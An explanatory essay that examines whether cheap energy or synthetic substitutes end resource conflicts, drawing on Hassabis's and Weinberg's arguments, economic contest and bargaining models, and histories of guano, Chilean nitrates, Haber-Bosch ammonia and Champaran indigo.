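# When cheaper technology did and did not end resource conflicts

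## The claim that cheap energy would end fights over resources

A resource conflict is a dispute over who controls or uses a natural resource such as water, farmland, oil or a mineral. Some of these disputes lead only to a lawsuit or a broken agreement, while others turn into riots, civil wars or wars between states. Scarcity is part of the reason people fight over resources, so people have long hoped that technology could end these disputes by making resources plentiful. A country that can make fresh water from the sea, for example, has less reason to threaten its neighbour over a river. There have been several tests of this idea. Chemists learned to make nitrates, which had come from mines, and indigo, which had come from plantations. Engineers learned to remove salt from seawater, and breeders produced wheat and rice with much larger harvests. People are discussing the idea again because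 some leaders of AI companies expect AI to bring abundance on a far larger scale.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argues that cheap energy would make life no longer zero-sum, "at least from a resource perspective", meaning that one side's gain would no longer be the other side's loss. He made the argument in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, an interview for TIME, when Perrigo (2025) asked how a world with human-level AI would come to share its wealth. Hassabis answered that AI would help scientists master fusion, ideal batteries or superconductors, and perhaps all three, after which energy would be clean and cost "basically zero". Cheap energy would end water shortages, because a desalination plant needs only energy and seawater. It would also be used to split seawater into hydrogen and oxygen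 for rocket fuel, which would open the asteroids to mining, though Hassabis allows decades for building the infrastructure.

Hassabis calls the problem at the start of such a chain a root-node problem, meaning a technical problem whose solution would make many others solvable. His model case is protein folding, the question of what three-dimensional shape a protein takes. In a conversation at Stanford, he said he chose it for its downstream effects on drug discovery and the understanding of disease (transcript in McDowell, 2026). DeepMind's AlphaFold system then predicted the structures. In *The future of intelligence*, the last 2025 episode of Google DeepMind's podcast, he put energy in the same class, saying that nearly free energy would make desalination viable "pretty much everywhere".

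The comparison with AlphaFold makes the case for energy look stronger than it is. DeepMind put about 200 million predicted protein structures into a public database, and some three million researchers in 190 countries now use them. Sending a copy of a file costs almost nothing, and DeepMind chose to give the files away, although Hassabis told the Stanford audience that they would have been hugely valuable to keep. With water or electricity, somebody has to pay for the plant and the pipes, and whoever owns them can charge for the water or power.

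Hassabis qualifies the claim himself. He told Perrigo that scarcity is "not the only source, but it's a major source of conflict". He added that people would probably still want power, and that this "has to be addressed politically". In the longest version of the argument, the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* (2025), he says that other "human foibles" would remain and that the next big question would be how to share the plenty fairly. The claim is therefore narrower than a forecast of world peace. In a world of cheap energy, a war over water would refute it, but a war over religion or succession would not.

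It is less clear which resources the claim covers. Perrigo objected that there would still be wealth to amass from mining asteroids, and that land is finite. Hassabis replied that many things are finite today, but that he was imagining a world in which resources are not. On the podcast, he listed land among the scarcities that would ease. His examples there of a zero-sum world also involved land, including a forest that either tigers or local villagers can have. Cheap energy can help in such a case. For instance, desalinated water could make a desert farmable and take some pressure off the forest. But people who fight over land often want a particular piece of it, such as a valley, port or holy site, which cheap energy can't duplicate.

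In 2026 Hassabis restated the claim more broadly and said less about fighting. In February, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that he expected a new golden era of discovery within 10 to 15 years, including breakthroughs in fusion or solar. At Stanford he spoke of "a non-zero sum world for the first time in humanity's existence", and said that such a world would need a new type of economic system and that a few companies or nations should not keep the benefits to themselves. In July he wrote more cautiously, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, that we "could" reach a point where resources no longer limit human progress. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) focused on that essay's main proposal, a US body to screen the most advanced models. The essay makes no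 claim about conflict over resources, so the claim to test is the one in the 2025 interviews.

### The same argument in 1966

Alvin Weinberg (1966) made this argument in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, a lecture he gave in New York that April. He directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government nuclear research centre. The lecture started from the difference between social and technical problems. A social problem exists because many people each behave in a way that harms the whole. To solve it, reformers must persuade them all to act differently, often against their own short-term interest. A technical project needs far fewer decisions. Weinberg said that mobilizing the Manhattan Project was relatively simple once President Roosevelt had decided to pursue the atomic bomb.

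Weinberg therefore asked how often a technological fix could replace social reform. Such a fix solves a social problem with a device instead of by changing how people behave. In his view, a fix could succeed fully by eliminating the problem, or partly by changing it enough to make a settlement more feasible.

Weinberg's best example was water. Americans had dealt with shortages as the Romans did, by building aqueducts, which he described as stealing water from someone too poor or too weak to prevent it. Southern California would take water from Northern California, and New York City from upstate New York. Reformers replied that people should use less. Weinberg thought that impractical and a little arrogant, and he preferred to desalinate seawater with power from enormous reactors. Water from the sea, he said, "deprives no one of his share of water". In the terms Hassabis would use later,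 desalination avoids the zero-sum competition that aqueducts involve.

Weinberg then moved from water to energy in general, where his argument very closely resembles Hassabis's. Countries would use very cheap nuclear power to split water and make ammonia fertilizer from the hydrogen, which would help feed the hungry. They could also smelt metals without coking coal, and electric cars would cut the world's dependence on crude oil. Each country could do these things regardless of its own coal or oil reserves, so cheap energy should lead to "energy autarky", or self-sufficiency, and then to self-sufficiency in many staples. Weinberg borrowed one proviso from the novelist H. G. Wells, who had written in 1914 that cheap energy could set the world free *if* everyone could get it.

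Weinberg thought the hydrogen bomb had made large wars too dangerous to start, but that this peace could not last while rich and poor nations stood so far apart. Cheap energy, he argued, could narrow the gap. His example was Israel's project to draw water from the Jordan River, which Arab states opposed. He thought they would be "much less set upon destroying" the project if Israel held a desalination plant in reserve, because the plant would cancel the effect of an attack.

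The reserve plant differs from the rest of his argument because its existence alone would give an attacker less to gain, even if it never ran or made water abundant. It would remove one target from the conflict between Israel and its neighbours but leave their other disagreements unresolved, so the two sides could remain at war even if the engineering succeeded completely.

Weinberg conceded at the end that technological solutions to social problems tend to be "metastable", a physicist's word for a state that survives small disturbances but collapses under a large one. They also tend "to replace one social problem with another". He said his own fixes did not get to the heart of the problem and were "at best temporary expedients", but that technology could buy time in which reformers might make their slower changes.

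Weinberg also doubted in the lecture that Americans would have worried nearly so much about a future energy shortage if nuclear power had not been on hand as a neat solution. His remark suggests that people who have a solution to scarcity may be too quick to diagnose it. Anyone who expects an energy breakthrough could make the same mistake when attributing a war to a shortage.

Both men turn to technology because they doubt that persuasion will work in time. Hassabis told Perrigo that he did not expect collective action on climate change to happen quickly enough, and that he saw more technology as the only way to solve it. Yet both arguments also depend on collective action, because Wells's proviso and Hassabis's call for fair sharing require governments and companies to agree on who gets the cheap energy. If they can't agree on emissions, both men need a further argument for why they would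 agree on sharing energy.

### The links of the chain

Stated as a chain, the claim has four links between a breakthrough and the end of a conflict:

1. The breakthrough lowers the price of the resource in the place where people use it.
2. The lower price shrinks what is worth fighting for.
3. The gains reach the people who would otherwise fight.
4. No new object of conflict takes the place of the old one.

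The price that matters is the one a farmer or household pays for water. Hassabis describes desalination as "just energy and sea water", which leaves out the plant, the pipeline and the pumping uphill. Weinberg included these costs and estimated that they made up most of the water's price. On the podcast, Hassabis limited the benefit to countries with a coast, a much narrower claim than "pretty much everywhere".

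When a resource gets cheaper, the winner of a fight over it sometimes gains less by controlling it. But a resource that sells cheaply in vast amounts can still earn its owner a fortune. A river supplies drinking water, but it also carries boats, turns turbines and marks borders, and cheaper drinking water does not make it less valuable for those other uses.

Cheap supply can also fail to reach the people with the grievance. A desalination plant on the coast may serve a city while herders two hundred kilometres inland keep fighting over a well. Anyone who made a living selling the scarce resource also earns less once it is cheap. A technology can therefore make a country richer on average while leaving the people most likely to fight as poor as before, or poorer.

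Perrigo's asteroids are one possible new object of conflict, and Weinberg's metastable fixes are a general warning. AI itself is a more immediate candidate. Hassabis's July essay describes an intense commercial and geopolitical race to build the technology that he hopes will end scarcity.

The claim requires all four steps to hold, so it is less likely to be true than any one of them. If each step had an 80 percent chance of holding, and the steps were independent, all four would hold only about 41 percent of the time (0.8⁴). The real steps are not independent, and 80 percent is only an illustration, but the example shows how someone can find every step plausible and still be wrong to expect the result. Even a spectacular breakthrough is weak evidence on its own that the fights would end, because it bears mostly on the price of energy.

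### Judging a case

Such a change can have four outcomes for a dispute. Suppose two countries quarrel over a river and the downstream one builds desalination plants.

- The dispute has *ended* if they stop contesting the river.
- It has *eased* if both keep their claims but the quarrel cools, with fewer threats or an agreement that holds.
- It has *moved* if they drop the river and quarrel over something else, such as the gas that fuels the plants.
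- It has *worsened* if the quarrel over the river grows, perhaps because the upstream country decides that its neighbour no longer needs the water and takes more.

Each verdict has to be about a named dispute, because the same plants might ease a quarrel between two governments and worsen one between a city and the fishermen beside its outflow pipe. An average of the two effects would describe neither dispute accurately. The wide definition of resource conflict also matters, because counting only wars would overlook a technology that prevented a hundred lawsuits and broken agreements.

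It is harder to tell how the technology affected the outcome. Suppose the downstream country opens its plants and signs a treaty five years later. The plants may have made the treaty possible, but the drought may also have broken, one side may have lost a war over something else, or a foreign patron may have paid both governments to sign. The sequence of events is the same under each explanation, so a case counts as evidence only if we ask what would have happened without the technology.

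Comparing disputes before and after desalination can overstate its effect. In an invented example, a group of countries had ten river disputes a year before they built desalination plants and six afterwards, while similar countries without plants went from ten to five over the same years. Something else was reducing disputes in both groups, and they fell slightly less in the countries with plants. The same method can also understate the effect. If a population doubles and its water disputes hold steady, the plants may have prevented many disputes.

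Countries also do not adopt technologies at random. Hassabis observes that only fairly wealthy countries, such as Singapore and Israel, desalinate today. Wealthy countries differ from poor ones in their courts, their armies and their ability to pay for a compromise, and any of these could affect how a river dispute ends. A government may also build plants because its dispute is going badly, in which case desalination will be correlated with conflict even if it helps resolve it.

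The best way to separate cause from correlation is a natural experiment, which uses a change outside the parties' control, such as a swing in world prices. A natural experiment is usually not available for a single historical dispute, but researchers can still check whether the quarrel had died down before the price fell, whether the parties changed their demands afterwards, and how similar disputes went where no cheap alternative appeared. Some claims can't be tested even in these ways. Weinberg credited the hydrogen bomb with the partial peace of the 1960s, and he may have been right, but there is no Cold War without the bomb to compare it with.

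## How a fall in price can raise or lower the incentive to fight

Economists usually model a fight over a resource as a contest in which each side pays for effort, such as soldiers, to improve its chance of winning a prize. The prize is whatever the winner would gain by controlling the resource. *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* (Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2025) defines conflict as any interaction in which the parties choose costly inputs that work against each other, so the same model can describe a lawsuit or a war over a river.

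Suppose two villages fight over a mine worth V to the winner. Each fighter costs w, the wage that person could earn by working instead (the opportunity cost of fighting). If one village fields x fighters and the other y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y), so 15 fighters against 5 have a 75 percent chance. *Economics of Conflict*, an overview of this research, compares such a formula to a production function, except that it turns arms into chances of victory rather than labour and machines into goods.

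The first village expects to gain Vx/(x + y) − wx. One more fighter adds Vy/(x + y)² to its expected winnings and costs w, so the village keeps recruiting until the added winnings equal w. The villages are identical, so they field the same number of fighters, and setting y = x turns the condition into V/(4x) = w. Each village therefore fields V/(4w) fighters, and the two together field V/(2w). Their combined wage bill is V/2, half the value of the mine.

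If the mine is worth $80,000 a year and a farmhand earns $2,000, each village fields 10 fighters. If the mine's value falls to $40,000, each fields 5. Weinberg and Hassabis are counting on this effect. But if the farm wage also falls, to $1,000, each village fields 10 fighters again. In this model, cheaper resources reduce fighting only if their value falls by a larger proportion than the wages of the people who might fight.

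The fighting shrinks with the prize but never stops, because a single fighter could take the mine from a village that fielded nobody. This result depends on using a formula in which the chance of winning depends on the ratio of the two forces. Hirshleifer's *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* compares that formula with one that uses the difference between the forces, so that a lone fighter gives a village only a slight edge. If the edge is 2 percentage points, that fighter is worth $2,400 when the prize is $120,000, but only $1,600 when it is $80,000. At a wage of $2,000, neither village would send a fighter for the lower prize. So a fall in price might end a conflict or only ease it, depending on how much a small advantage in force raises the chance of winning.

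### When the prize and the wage move together

The village example assumed a fixed wage. *Workers, Warriors, and Criminals* (Dal Bó and Dal Bó, 2008) models how wages and prizes change together across a whole economy. The economy has a capital-intensive industry, such as oil, which uses a lot of equipment per worker, and a labour-intensive one, such as coffee. Workers can leave both industries and live by taking other people's income, as thieves or guerrillas do. They move until raiding and honest work pay the same.

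The number of raiders then depends only on the ratio between the return on capital and the wage. In one of the paper's examples, with 100 workers and 100 units of capital, the number of raiders is 100 times that ratio, minus 50. If a unit of capital earns 80 percent of what a worker earns, 30 of the 100 workers are raiders. If both incomes double, there are still 30 raiders. If capital earns 90 percent of the wage, there are 40.

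A rise in the price of oil increases the incentive to fight. The oil industry expands but needs few workers, while the coffee industry shrinks and lays off many, so wages fall just as there is more to steal. A rise in the price of coffee has the opposite effect. Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite a study of Colombia by Dube and Vargas, who found that conflict increased both when coffee became cheaper and when oil became more expensive.

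More surprisingly, better technology in the capital-intensive industry also increases conflict. The model describes a small country that sells at world prices, so a more productive oil industry has the same effect as a higher oil price. In a second example, a 5 percent improvement raises the country's total output, but larger improvements reduce it because so many workers turn to raiding. This result is worrying for a country that gets a new energy technology before others do, but less so if every country gets it, because the world price would then fall and could cancel the effect.

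The result also holds only if raiding uses more labour, relative to capital, than the economy as a whole. This is true of a militia with rifles but not of a modern air force, so I would apply the model to crime and civil war, not to wars between states.

One remedy in the paper is to tax capital and use the money to subsidize wages. This reduces the number of raiders, and sometimes reduces theft so much that owners of capital gain despite the tax. In this model, the sharing that Hassabis calls for would also reduce fighting if it were done through wages.

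### The ceiling price

A substitute limits how much a contested resource can be worth. Suppose a country can desalinate seawater for $0.50 per cubic metre or take water from a disputed river for $0.10. Nobody who can buy desalinated water at $0.50 would pay more than that for river water, so each cubic metre from the river saves at most $0.40. A country that seized 100 million cubic metres a year would therefore gain at most $40 million a year, however much its people needed water.

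At an interest rate of 5 percent, $40 million a year forever is worth $800 million today. Two equal rivals in the contest model would spend a total of $400 million fighting over it. If the cost of desalination fell to $0.30, the yearly gain would fall to $20 million and the spending would halve. At $0.10, there would be nothing to gain from taking the river for its water. The desalination plant would not have to run for this to be true, as in Weinberg's Jordan example.

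Now suppose that the cost of desalination stays the same, but engineers find a way to pump and clean river water for only $0.05 per cubic metre. The ceiling is still $0.50, so the river is now worth up to $45 million a year. Cheaper desalination lowers the river's value, while cheaper pumping and cleaning raises it. Cheap energy can do either, because pumps and desalination plants both need power. It raises the river's value if it saves more per cubic metre on river water than on desalination, and lowers it if it saves less.

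The ceiling also differs from place to place. If moving desalinated water to an inland valley adds $1.00 per cubic metre, the ceiling there is $1.50, and seizing the same amount of river water could be worth up to $140 million a year.

### How demand changes the prize

Oil, metals and grain trade on world markets, so a new technology's effect on the incentive to fight depends on how many producers get it. Suppose a mine digs 1,000 tonnes a year at a cost of $80 a tonne and sells them at the world price of $100. Its rent, the income above cost, is $20,000 a year. If only this mine gets a machine that cuts its cost to $60 a tonne, the rent doubles to $40,000 and the mine becomes a better target. If every mine gets the machine and the world price drops to $70, the rent falls to $10,000.

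How far the price drops depends on demand elasticity, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. Suppose a breakthrough raises world supply by 5 percent. If the elasticity is 2, the price falls by only about 2.4 percent, and sellers' total revenue rises by about 2.5 percent. If the elasticity is 0.1, the price falls by 39 percent, and revenue falls by more than a third. Greater supply raises total revenue when the elasticity is above 1 and lowers it when the elasticity is below 1.

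In *A Dynamic Theory of Resource Wars* (2011), Acemoglu, Golosov and colleagues model how the incentive to fight depends on whether the elasticity of demand is above or below 1. In their model, one country owns a resource that will run out, and another buys it. In each period the buyer decides how much to arm and whether to invade. An invader captures part of the remaining stock, and a better-armed invader captures more. As the stock runs down, its price rises. With an elasticity below 1, the price rises by a greater proportion than the quantity falls, so the remaining stock becomes more valuable and the buyer arms more heavily. With an elasticity above 1, the remaining stock loses value and the buyer disarms.

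In one version of the model, several buyers compete for the resource, and a formula gives how much each of them arms. If a discovery doubles the stock, each buyer's arms fall by half when the elasticity of demand is 0.5, but rise by 41 percent when it is 2. Acemoglu and colleagues cite estimates for oil of 0.01 to 0.1 in the short run, and higher but still below 1 in the long run, so more oil should reduce arming. I trust the formula for the direction of the effect but not for its size, because at an elasticity of 0.1 it implies that halving the stock would multiply arms by 512, which no country could afford.

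The worst case in the model is a scarce resource with inelastic demand that many competing firms sell. War is then certain if an invader could capture a large enough part of the stock, however terrible the war would be for the seller's country. Firms that expect an invasion sell as much as they can beforehand, which depletes the stock and brings the invasion forward. The seller's government can sometimes prevent the war by slowing extraction and offering the buyer better terms. But the buyer gets those terms only by staying armed, and the yearly expense of doing so can itself make war the better choice for the buyer.

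Acemoglu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the cedars of ancient Lebanon, which Egypt needed for boats, temples and funerals. The forests dwindled, and nothing could replace the tallest trees. When the Assyrian king Tiglath-Pileser III banned timber exports to Egypt in the 730s BC, the Egyptians backed rebellions against Assyria in Palestine. The story fits the model but is only a weak test of it, because Acemoglu and colleagues chose it as an illustration.

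Depletion can raise the incentive to fight when buyers have no substitute for the resource. Suppose a country sells 100 units a year at $1 each, and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5. If supply falls to 25 units, the price rises to $16 and revenue rises from $100 to $400. But if buyers can get a substitute for $4, the price stops at $4 and the 25 units bring in only $100. Once the price reaches that limit, further depletion makes the stock less valuable, so the buyer eventually has less reason to arm. A substitute can prevent this kind of war even if it is fairly expensive.

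### Why a deal can fail

A resource's value explains why a country wants it, but not why the country would fight for it instead of negotiating. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, pointed out that because war is costly for both sides, there should be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose that A and B dispute a river worth 100, that A has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, and that war would cost each side 10. A expects 60 − 10 = 50 from fighting and B expects 40 − 10 = 30. Any deal that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves both at least as well off as war.

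Such a deal exists whatever the river is worth. If it is worth 1,000, A can accept 590 or more, and B can let A have as much as 610. If it is worth 10, each side would do better to accept nothing than to fight. So a high price can't explain a war on its own. But it leaves less room for error, because the acceptable deals cover 20 percent of the river's value when it is worth 100 and only 2 percent when it is worth 1,000.

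A side can misjudge its chance of winning because its rival has private information. Suppose A thinks it has an 80 percent chance of winning, while B puts its own chance at 60 percent because it knows things about its army that A doesn't. If the river is worth 100 and war would cost each side 10, A demands at least 70 and B at least 50, so no split satisfies both. They could in principle share what they know, but each has a reason to exaggerate its strength. Fearon's example is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Japan could not convince Russia of the Japanese army's quality just by announcing it, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

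A fall in price can make a deal possible again even if the two sides still disagree about their chances. If the river is worth only 40, A demands 0.8 × 40 − 10 = 22 and B demands 0.6 × 40 − 10 = 14. The demands add up to 36, which is less than the river's value, so both can be met. With these numbers, the two sides can agree whenever the river is worth less than 50.

War can also come from a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to war fails because one side can't guarantee that it will keep the deal later. Suppose the river is worth 100 a year for two years. A war costs each side 20, and the winner keeps the river for whatever time remains. B has a 70 percent chance of winning this year, but A is building up its army, so B's chance will fall to 30 percent next year.

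- If B fights now, it expects 0.7 × 200 − 20 = 120.
- If B waits, the most A can give it this year is the whole river, worth 100. Next year A will offer only what B could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10. B's total is 110.

So B attacks, even though both would do better if B got 65 each year. B would then have 130 in total and A would have 70, compared with the 40 A expects from war. But B has no reason to believe that A will still hand over 65 once A is stronger.

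If the price of water falls until the river is worth 40 a year, B expects only 0.7 × 80 − 20 = 36 from attacking, and A can beat that by offering B the whole river for the first year, which is worth 40. This works because the cost of war stayed at 20. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) assumes instead that war destroys a fixed fraction of the disputed resource. A lower price then reduces the gains and costs of war in the same proportion, so the commitment problem remains. Cheaper resources should therefore do more to prevent war when its main costs are soldiers and weapons than when they are destroyed wells and dams.

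Powell shows more generally that such deals collapse when power shifts within one period by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. New technology can cause such a shift. Suppose an upstream country gets its way by threatening to withhold water, and its neighbour starts building desalination plants. The plants will give the neighbour a better alternative if negotiations fail. The upstream country may press its claims before they open, so the dispute could worsen during construction and ease afterwards.

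A substitute can also remove a commitment problem. Fearon argues that the 1991 war over Kuwait aimed to stop Iraq from becoming a dominant oil power with leverage over the United States, which relied on oil. If the United States had had a cheap replacement for oil, it would have had less to fear from such a power.

Fearon also considers goods that the parties can't divide, such as a throne. He doubts that they explain many wars, because rivals can compensate each other with money or take turns. He notes that Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts among families. Powell goes further and treats indivisibility as another commitment problem. Two countries that both want a holy site could draw lots for it, with the same odds of winning as in a war but without the deaths. However, the loser might refuse to hand over the site, and cheap energy would not make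 it keep its word.

### Scarcity or abundance?

Researchers disagree about whether scarcity or abundance is more dangerous. In *Environmental Scarcities and Violent Conflict* (1994), Thomas Homer-Dixon of the University of Toronto argued that shortages of water, forests and especially fertile land were already contributing to violence in poor countries. He expected this violence to be persistent, diffuse and mostly within countries. According to a summary from the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, the Oslo peace researcher Gleditsch replied that this literature neglected political and economic causes and that some of its models were too complex to test.

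The opposing view is the resource curse, the idea that countries rich in oil, diamonds or other valuable resources suffer more conflict because there is more to seize. Dal Bó and Dal Bó cite work by Collier and Hoeffler and by Ross in support, but also show how the evidence could mislead. War pulls workers out of labour-intensive industries, so mining and oil make up a larger share of the remaining economy. A country might therefore depend on oil because it is at war.

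The two views are easier to reconcile than they look. In the contest model, fighting depends on the prize divided by the wage. A farmer whose land dries up has a lower wage, and a province that strikes oil has a bigger prize, so both changes lead to more fighting. The views do give different advice about technology, as do the other mechanisms:

| Mechanism | Conflict should shrink if | Conflict should persist or grow if |
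| --- | --- | --- |
| Contest for a prize | The prize falls by more than wages, in proportion | Wages fall by as much as the prize, or more |
| Capital and labour | Wages rise relative to the return on capital | The technology mainly rewards owners of capital |
| Ceiling price | A substitute gets cheaper where the disputants live | The contested resource gets cheaper to extract |
| Demand elasticity | Supply grows and demand is inelastic | Supply grows and demand is elastic |
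| Bargaining | The prize falls while the costs of war stay high | The technology shifts power quickly from one side to the other |
| Scarcity school | Poor people get more water, food or usable land | The new supply doesn't reach them |
| Resource curse | Rents from oil or minerals fall | A new resource becomes worth seizing |

The effect of a fall in grain prices on the incentive to fight is especially hard to predict. Farmhands may earn less, which makes fighting more attractive to them. But families who buy their food can afford more of it, and farmland becomes less valuable to seize. The net effect could differ between two neighbouring districts if one sells grain and the other buys it.

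## Nitrates and indigo: what happened when a substitute destroyed the prize

Nitrates are the best historical case for the claim that cheap substitutes end resource conflicts. Governments fought over them in the nineteenth century, chemists then learned to make them using nitrogen from the air, and no country would go to war for a nitrate deposit today. Chemists also learned to make indigo, a blue dye, but in one Indian district the synthetic dye made an old quarrel worse.

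### Why countries fought over guano and saltpetre

Plants need nitrogen, but most can't take it from the air and have to get it from the soil. In the 1840s, farmers in Europe and North America began to buy guano, the dried droppings of seabirds, which is rich in nitrogen. It lay many metres deep on islands off Peru, where there is almost no rain to wash it away. Miners in the Atacama Desert dug saltpetre (sodium nitrate), which farmers also used as fertiliser and arms makers used for explosives. Both were easy to tax because they were shipped out through a few ports. By the 1860s, guano supplied more than half of the Peruvian government's revenue.

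Peru charged monopoly prices for guano, and American farmers complained. Congress responded with the Guano Islands Act of 1856, which let a US citizen who found guano on an uninhabited island outside any other government's control claim the island for the United States. The president could use the navy to defend the claim. The country could give up the island once the guano was gone, so Congress evidently wanted the guano more than the land. Americans claimed dozens of islands, including Navassa, which Haiti considered its own. Mining there stopped in 1898, but Haiti still claims the island.

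In 1864 a Spanish fleet seized the Chincha Islands, Peru's richest source of guano, in a quarrel over debts and the treatment of Spanish settlers. Spain held the islands to make Peru pay, because the Peruvian government could hardly function without them. Peru's president agreed to pay an indemnity and got the islands back, but his opponents overthrew him. Peru and Chile fought Spain together, and the Spanish fleet bombarded Valparaíso and Callao in 1866 before going home.

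A much bigger war began in 1879 over saltpetre. Bolivia then had a Pacific coast, but Chilean and British investors ran much of the nitrate business there. Chile and Bolivia had agreed in 1866 to share the taxes on minerals from both sides of their border, as Engelsberg Ideas' *The world that saltpetre built* recounts. A new treaty in 1874 let Bolivia keep all the tax revenue from its side in return for a promise not to raise taxes on Chilean nitrate companies for 25 years.

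Bolivia broke the promise after four years. In 1878 it taxed exported nitrate at ten centavos per quintal (about 46 kilograms), partly to pay for rebuilding after an earthquake and tsunami, according to Origins' *The War of the Pacific and the Fate of South America*. The Chilean-British company that worked the deposits refused to pay, and Bolivia prepared to auction the company's property. Chile landed troops on 14 February 1879, and Bolivia declared war two weeks later in alliance with Peru.

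The tax was too small to be worth a war. But if Bolivia could break a 25-year promise after four years, it could raise the tax again whenever it liked. This is the kind of commitment problem Fearon and Powell describe, and Chile solved it by taking the land.

Peru ceded Tarapacá, its main nitrate province, in 1883, and a truce the next year left Bolivia's whole coast under Chilean control. Nitrate duties soon supplied about half of the Chilean government's revenue. They also displaced other taxes, a change that *The War of the Pacific and Chilean public revenues* (Sabaté and Peres-Cajías, 2025) traces to the conquest. Wealthy Chileans stopped paying direct taxes, so the state came to depend on the price of one commodity.

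### Making ammonia from air

Air is almost four-fifths nitrogen, but the two atoms in each nitrogen molecule hold together so tightly that few living things can use it. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber built a small apparatus that combined nitrogen with hydrogen to make ammonia. Carl Bosch, an industrial chemist at the company BASF, turned Haber's method into a factory process, which began production in September 1913. The Haber-Bosch process works as follows:

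1. The factory separates nitrogen from air and makes hydrogen. Early factories made the hydrogen from steam and hot coke, while most now use natural gas.
2. Compressors squeeze the two gases to about 200 times atmospheric pressure. One molecule of nitrogen and three of hydrogen make two of ammonia (N₂ + 3H₂ → 2NH₃). The ammonia takes up less room than the ingredients, so high pressure favours it.
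3. The gases flow over an iron catalyst at 400 to 500°C. The catalyst speeds up the reaction without the need for even higher temperatures, which would break the ammonia apart again.
4. Only part of the gas reacts on each pass. The factory cools the mixture until the ammonia turns liquid, drains it off and sends the rest round again.

A second process, which Wilhelm Ostwald had developed earlier, turns ammonia into nitric acid, the starting point for nitrate fertilizer and most explosives. A country with coal and good engineers could now make the nitrates it used to import from the Atacama.

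Chile supplied almost four-fifths of the world's nitrogen in the 1890s and over half in 1913, according to 1914-1918-online's *Nitrate Production in Latin America*. By 1928 its share had fallen to about 24 percent, based on the Southland Times (1929) figures of 390,300 tons out of 1,657,300. Haber-Bosch was only part of the reason, because much of the decline came before 1913. Coke ovens, which give off ammonia as a by-product, supplied about as much nitrogen as Chile did in 1928.

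Chile's share of the market fell, but the market grew so much that Chile mined about 3.2 million tonnes of nitrate in 1928, up from 2.8 million in 1913. It lost rent, however, because it had to compete with the new factories after the war. In New York, a short ton of sodium nitrate had sold for $44 to $52 in 1912 and 1913, and USGS's *Our Mineral Supplies* put the price at $75 by early 1917, when armies needed it for explosives. The Evening Post's *Great Nitrate Agreement* (1929) reported that Chilean, British and German producers had agreed that year on a set of lower prices.

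The Chilean government then decided to abolish its export tax so that the mines could match synthetic prices. The tax had raised $30 million the year before, according to Time's *Nitrate Trust*, or roughly $10 a tonne. In exchange, the government was to receive dividends from a new national nitrate company, which collapsed within three years. The Great Depression was partly to blame, but the government had agreed to give up the tax before the worst of it. Synthetic nitrogen had put a ceiling on the price of saltpetre. Once factories could sell nitrogen for little more than the cost of digging and shipping saltpetre, there was hardly anything left to tax, even though Chile still had plenty of nitrate.

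### What became of the nitrate disputes

Nobody fights for nitrate deposits now, although Chile still mines them. Nitrate cargoes remained at risk for longer. The industry had recovered from bankruptcy by the Second World War, and *Fertilizer for Victory*, a paper on the wartime trade, describes how the US government took control of the supply to American farmers. In May 1942 a German submarine sank the *Ogontz*, which was carrying nitrate from Chile, and nineteen of the crew died. A spy had reported the ship and its cargo eleven days earlier. But German submarines were attacking Allied ships of all kinds, so the sinking is weak evidence that nitrate was still a prize.

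Bolivia has maintained its claim to a coast long after nitrates lost their value. The International Court of Justice's *Obligation to Negotiate Access to the Pacific Ocean* (2018) traces the dispute through more than a century of treaties and letters. In 1904 Bolivia recognized the lost territory as Chile's "absolutely and in perpetuity". In return, Chile built a railway from the port of Arica towards La Paz and let Bolivian goods pass freely through its ports. Six years later, the Bolivian government wrote that the country "cannot live isolated from the sea". In 1920 it asked the League of Nations to revise the treaty, without success. After decades of intermittent talks, it sued Chile in 2013 for refusing to negotiate.

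The court ruled 12 to 3 in 2018 that Chile had no legal obligation to negotiate, but added that its finding should not stop the two countries from talking. Bolivia's president, Evo Morales, promised to keep pursuing the claim, according to Peoples Dispatch's *Bolivia vows to pursue claim to access to the sea* (2018).

Bolivia was already bargaining for a port while nitrates were extremely valuable. In 1895, eighteen years before BASF opened its ammonia factory, Chile and Bolivia signed a treaty that could have given Bolivia the provinces of Tacna and Arica. These lay north of the main nitrate fields, and Bolivia wanted them for access to the sea. The treaty never took effect, and cheap ammonia did not give Bolivia a port. The territory Bolivia had lost also contains Chuquicamata, one of the world's largest copper mines, so it remained valuable after nitrates became cheap.

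Synthetic ammonia also helped Germany keep fighting in the First World War. Germany had bought about a third of Chile's nitrate exports in 1913, but the British blockade cut its purchases to zero from 1915. Factories using the Haber and Ostwald processes then supplied German explosives makers. Germany also got nitrogen from coke-oven ammonia and from cyanamide, which is made using nitrogen from the air, so it is hard to say how much sooner it would have run out of shells without Haber-Bosch. But synthetic ammonia made Britain's attempt to weaken Germany by withholding nitrate much less effective.

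In the contest model, synthetic ammonia had two opposing effects. It lowered the value of the Atacama as a prize, but it also made it easier for a blockaded country that needed explosives to keep fighting. The effect on fighting came first and mattered more in 1915. In the longer run, synthetic ammonia also supplied fertilizer for much larger harvests.

### Indigo and the tenants of Champaran

British planters in Bengal and neighbouring Bihar grew much of the world's indigo. BASF began selling a synthetic version in 1897. The planters resisted losing their income, and their tenants bore much of the loss.

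Rajendra Prasad's *Satyagraha in Champaran* describes one district in Bihar in detail. Prasad, a lawyer who later became India's first president, worked there with Mohandas Gandhi, so he was hardly neutral, but he reprints official figures and court judgments. Planters in Champaran leased whole villages from large estates and collected the rents. Under the *tinkathia* system, a tenant had to grow indigo on three-twentieths of his land and sell it to the planter at a fixed price. One tenant told a reporter in 1908 that he could earn 40 to 50 rupees per bigha (the local unit of land) from his own crops, compared with 19 from indigo.

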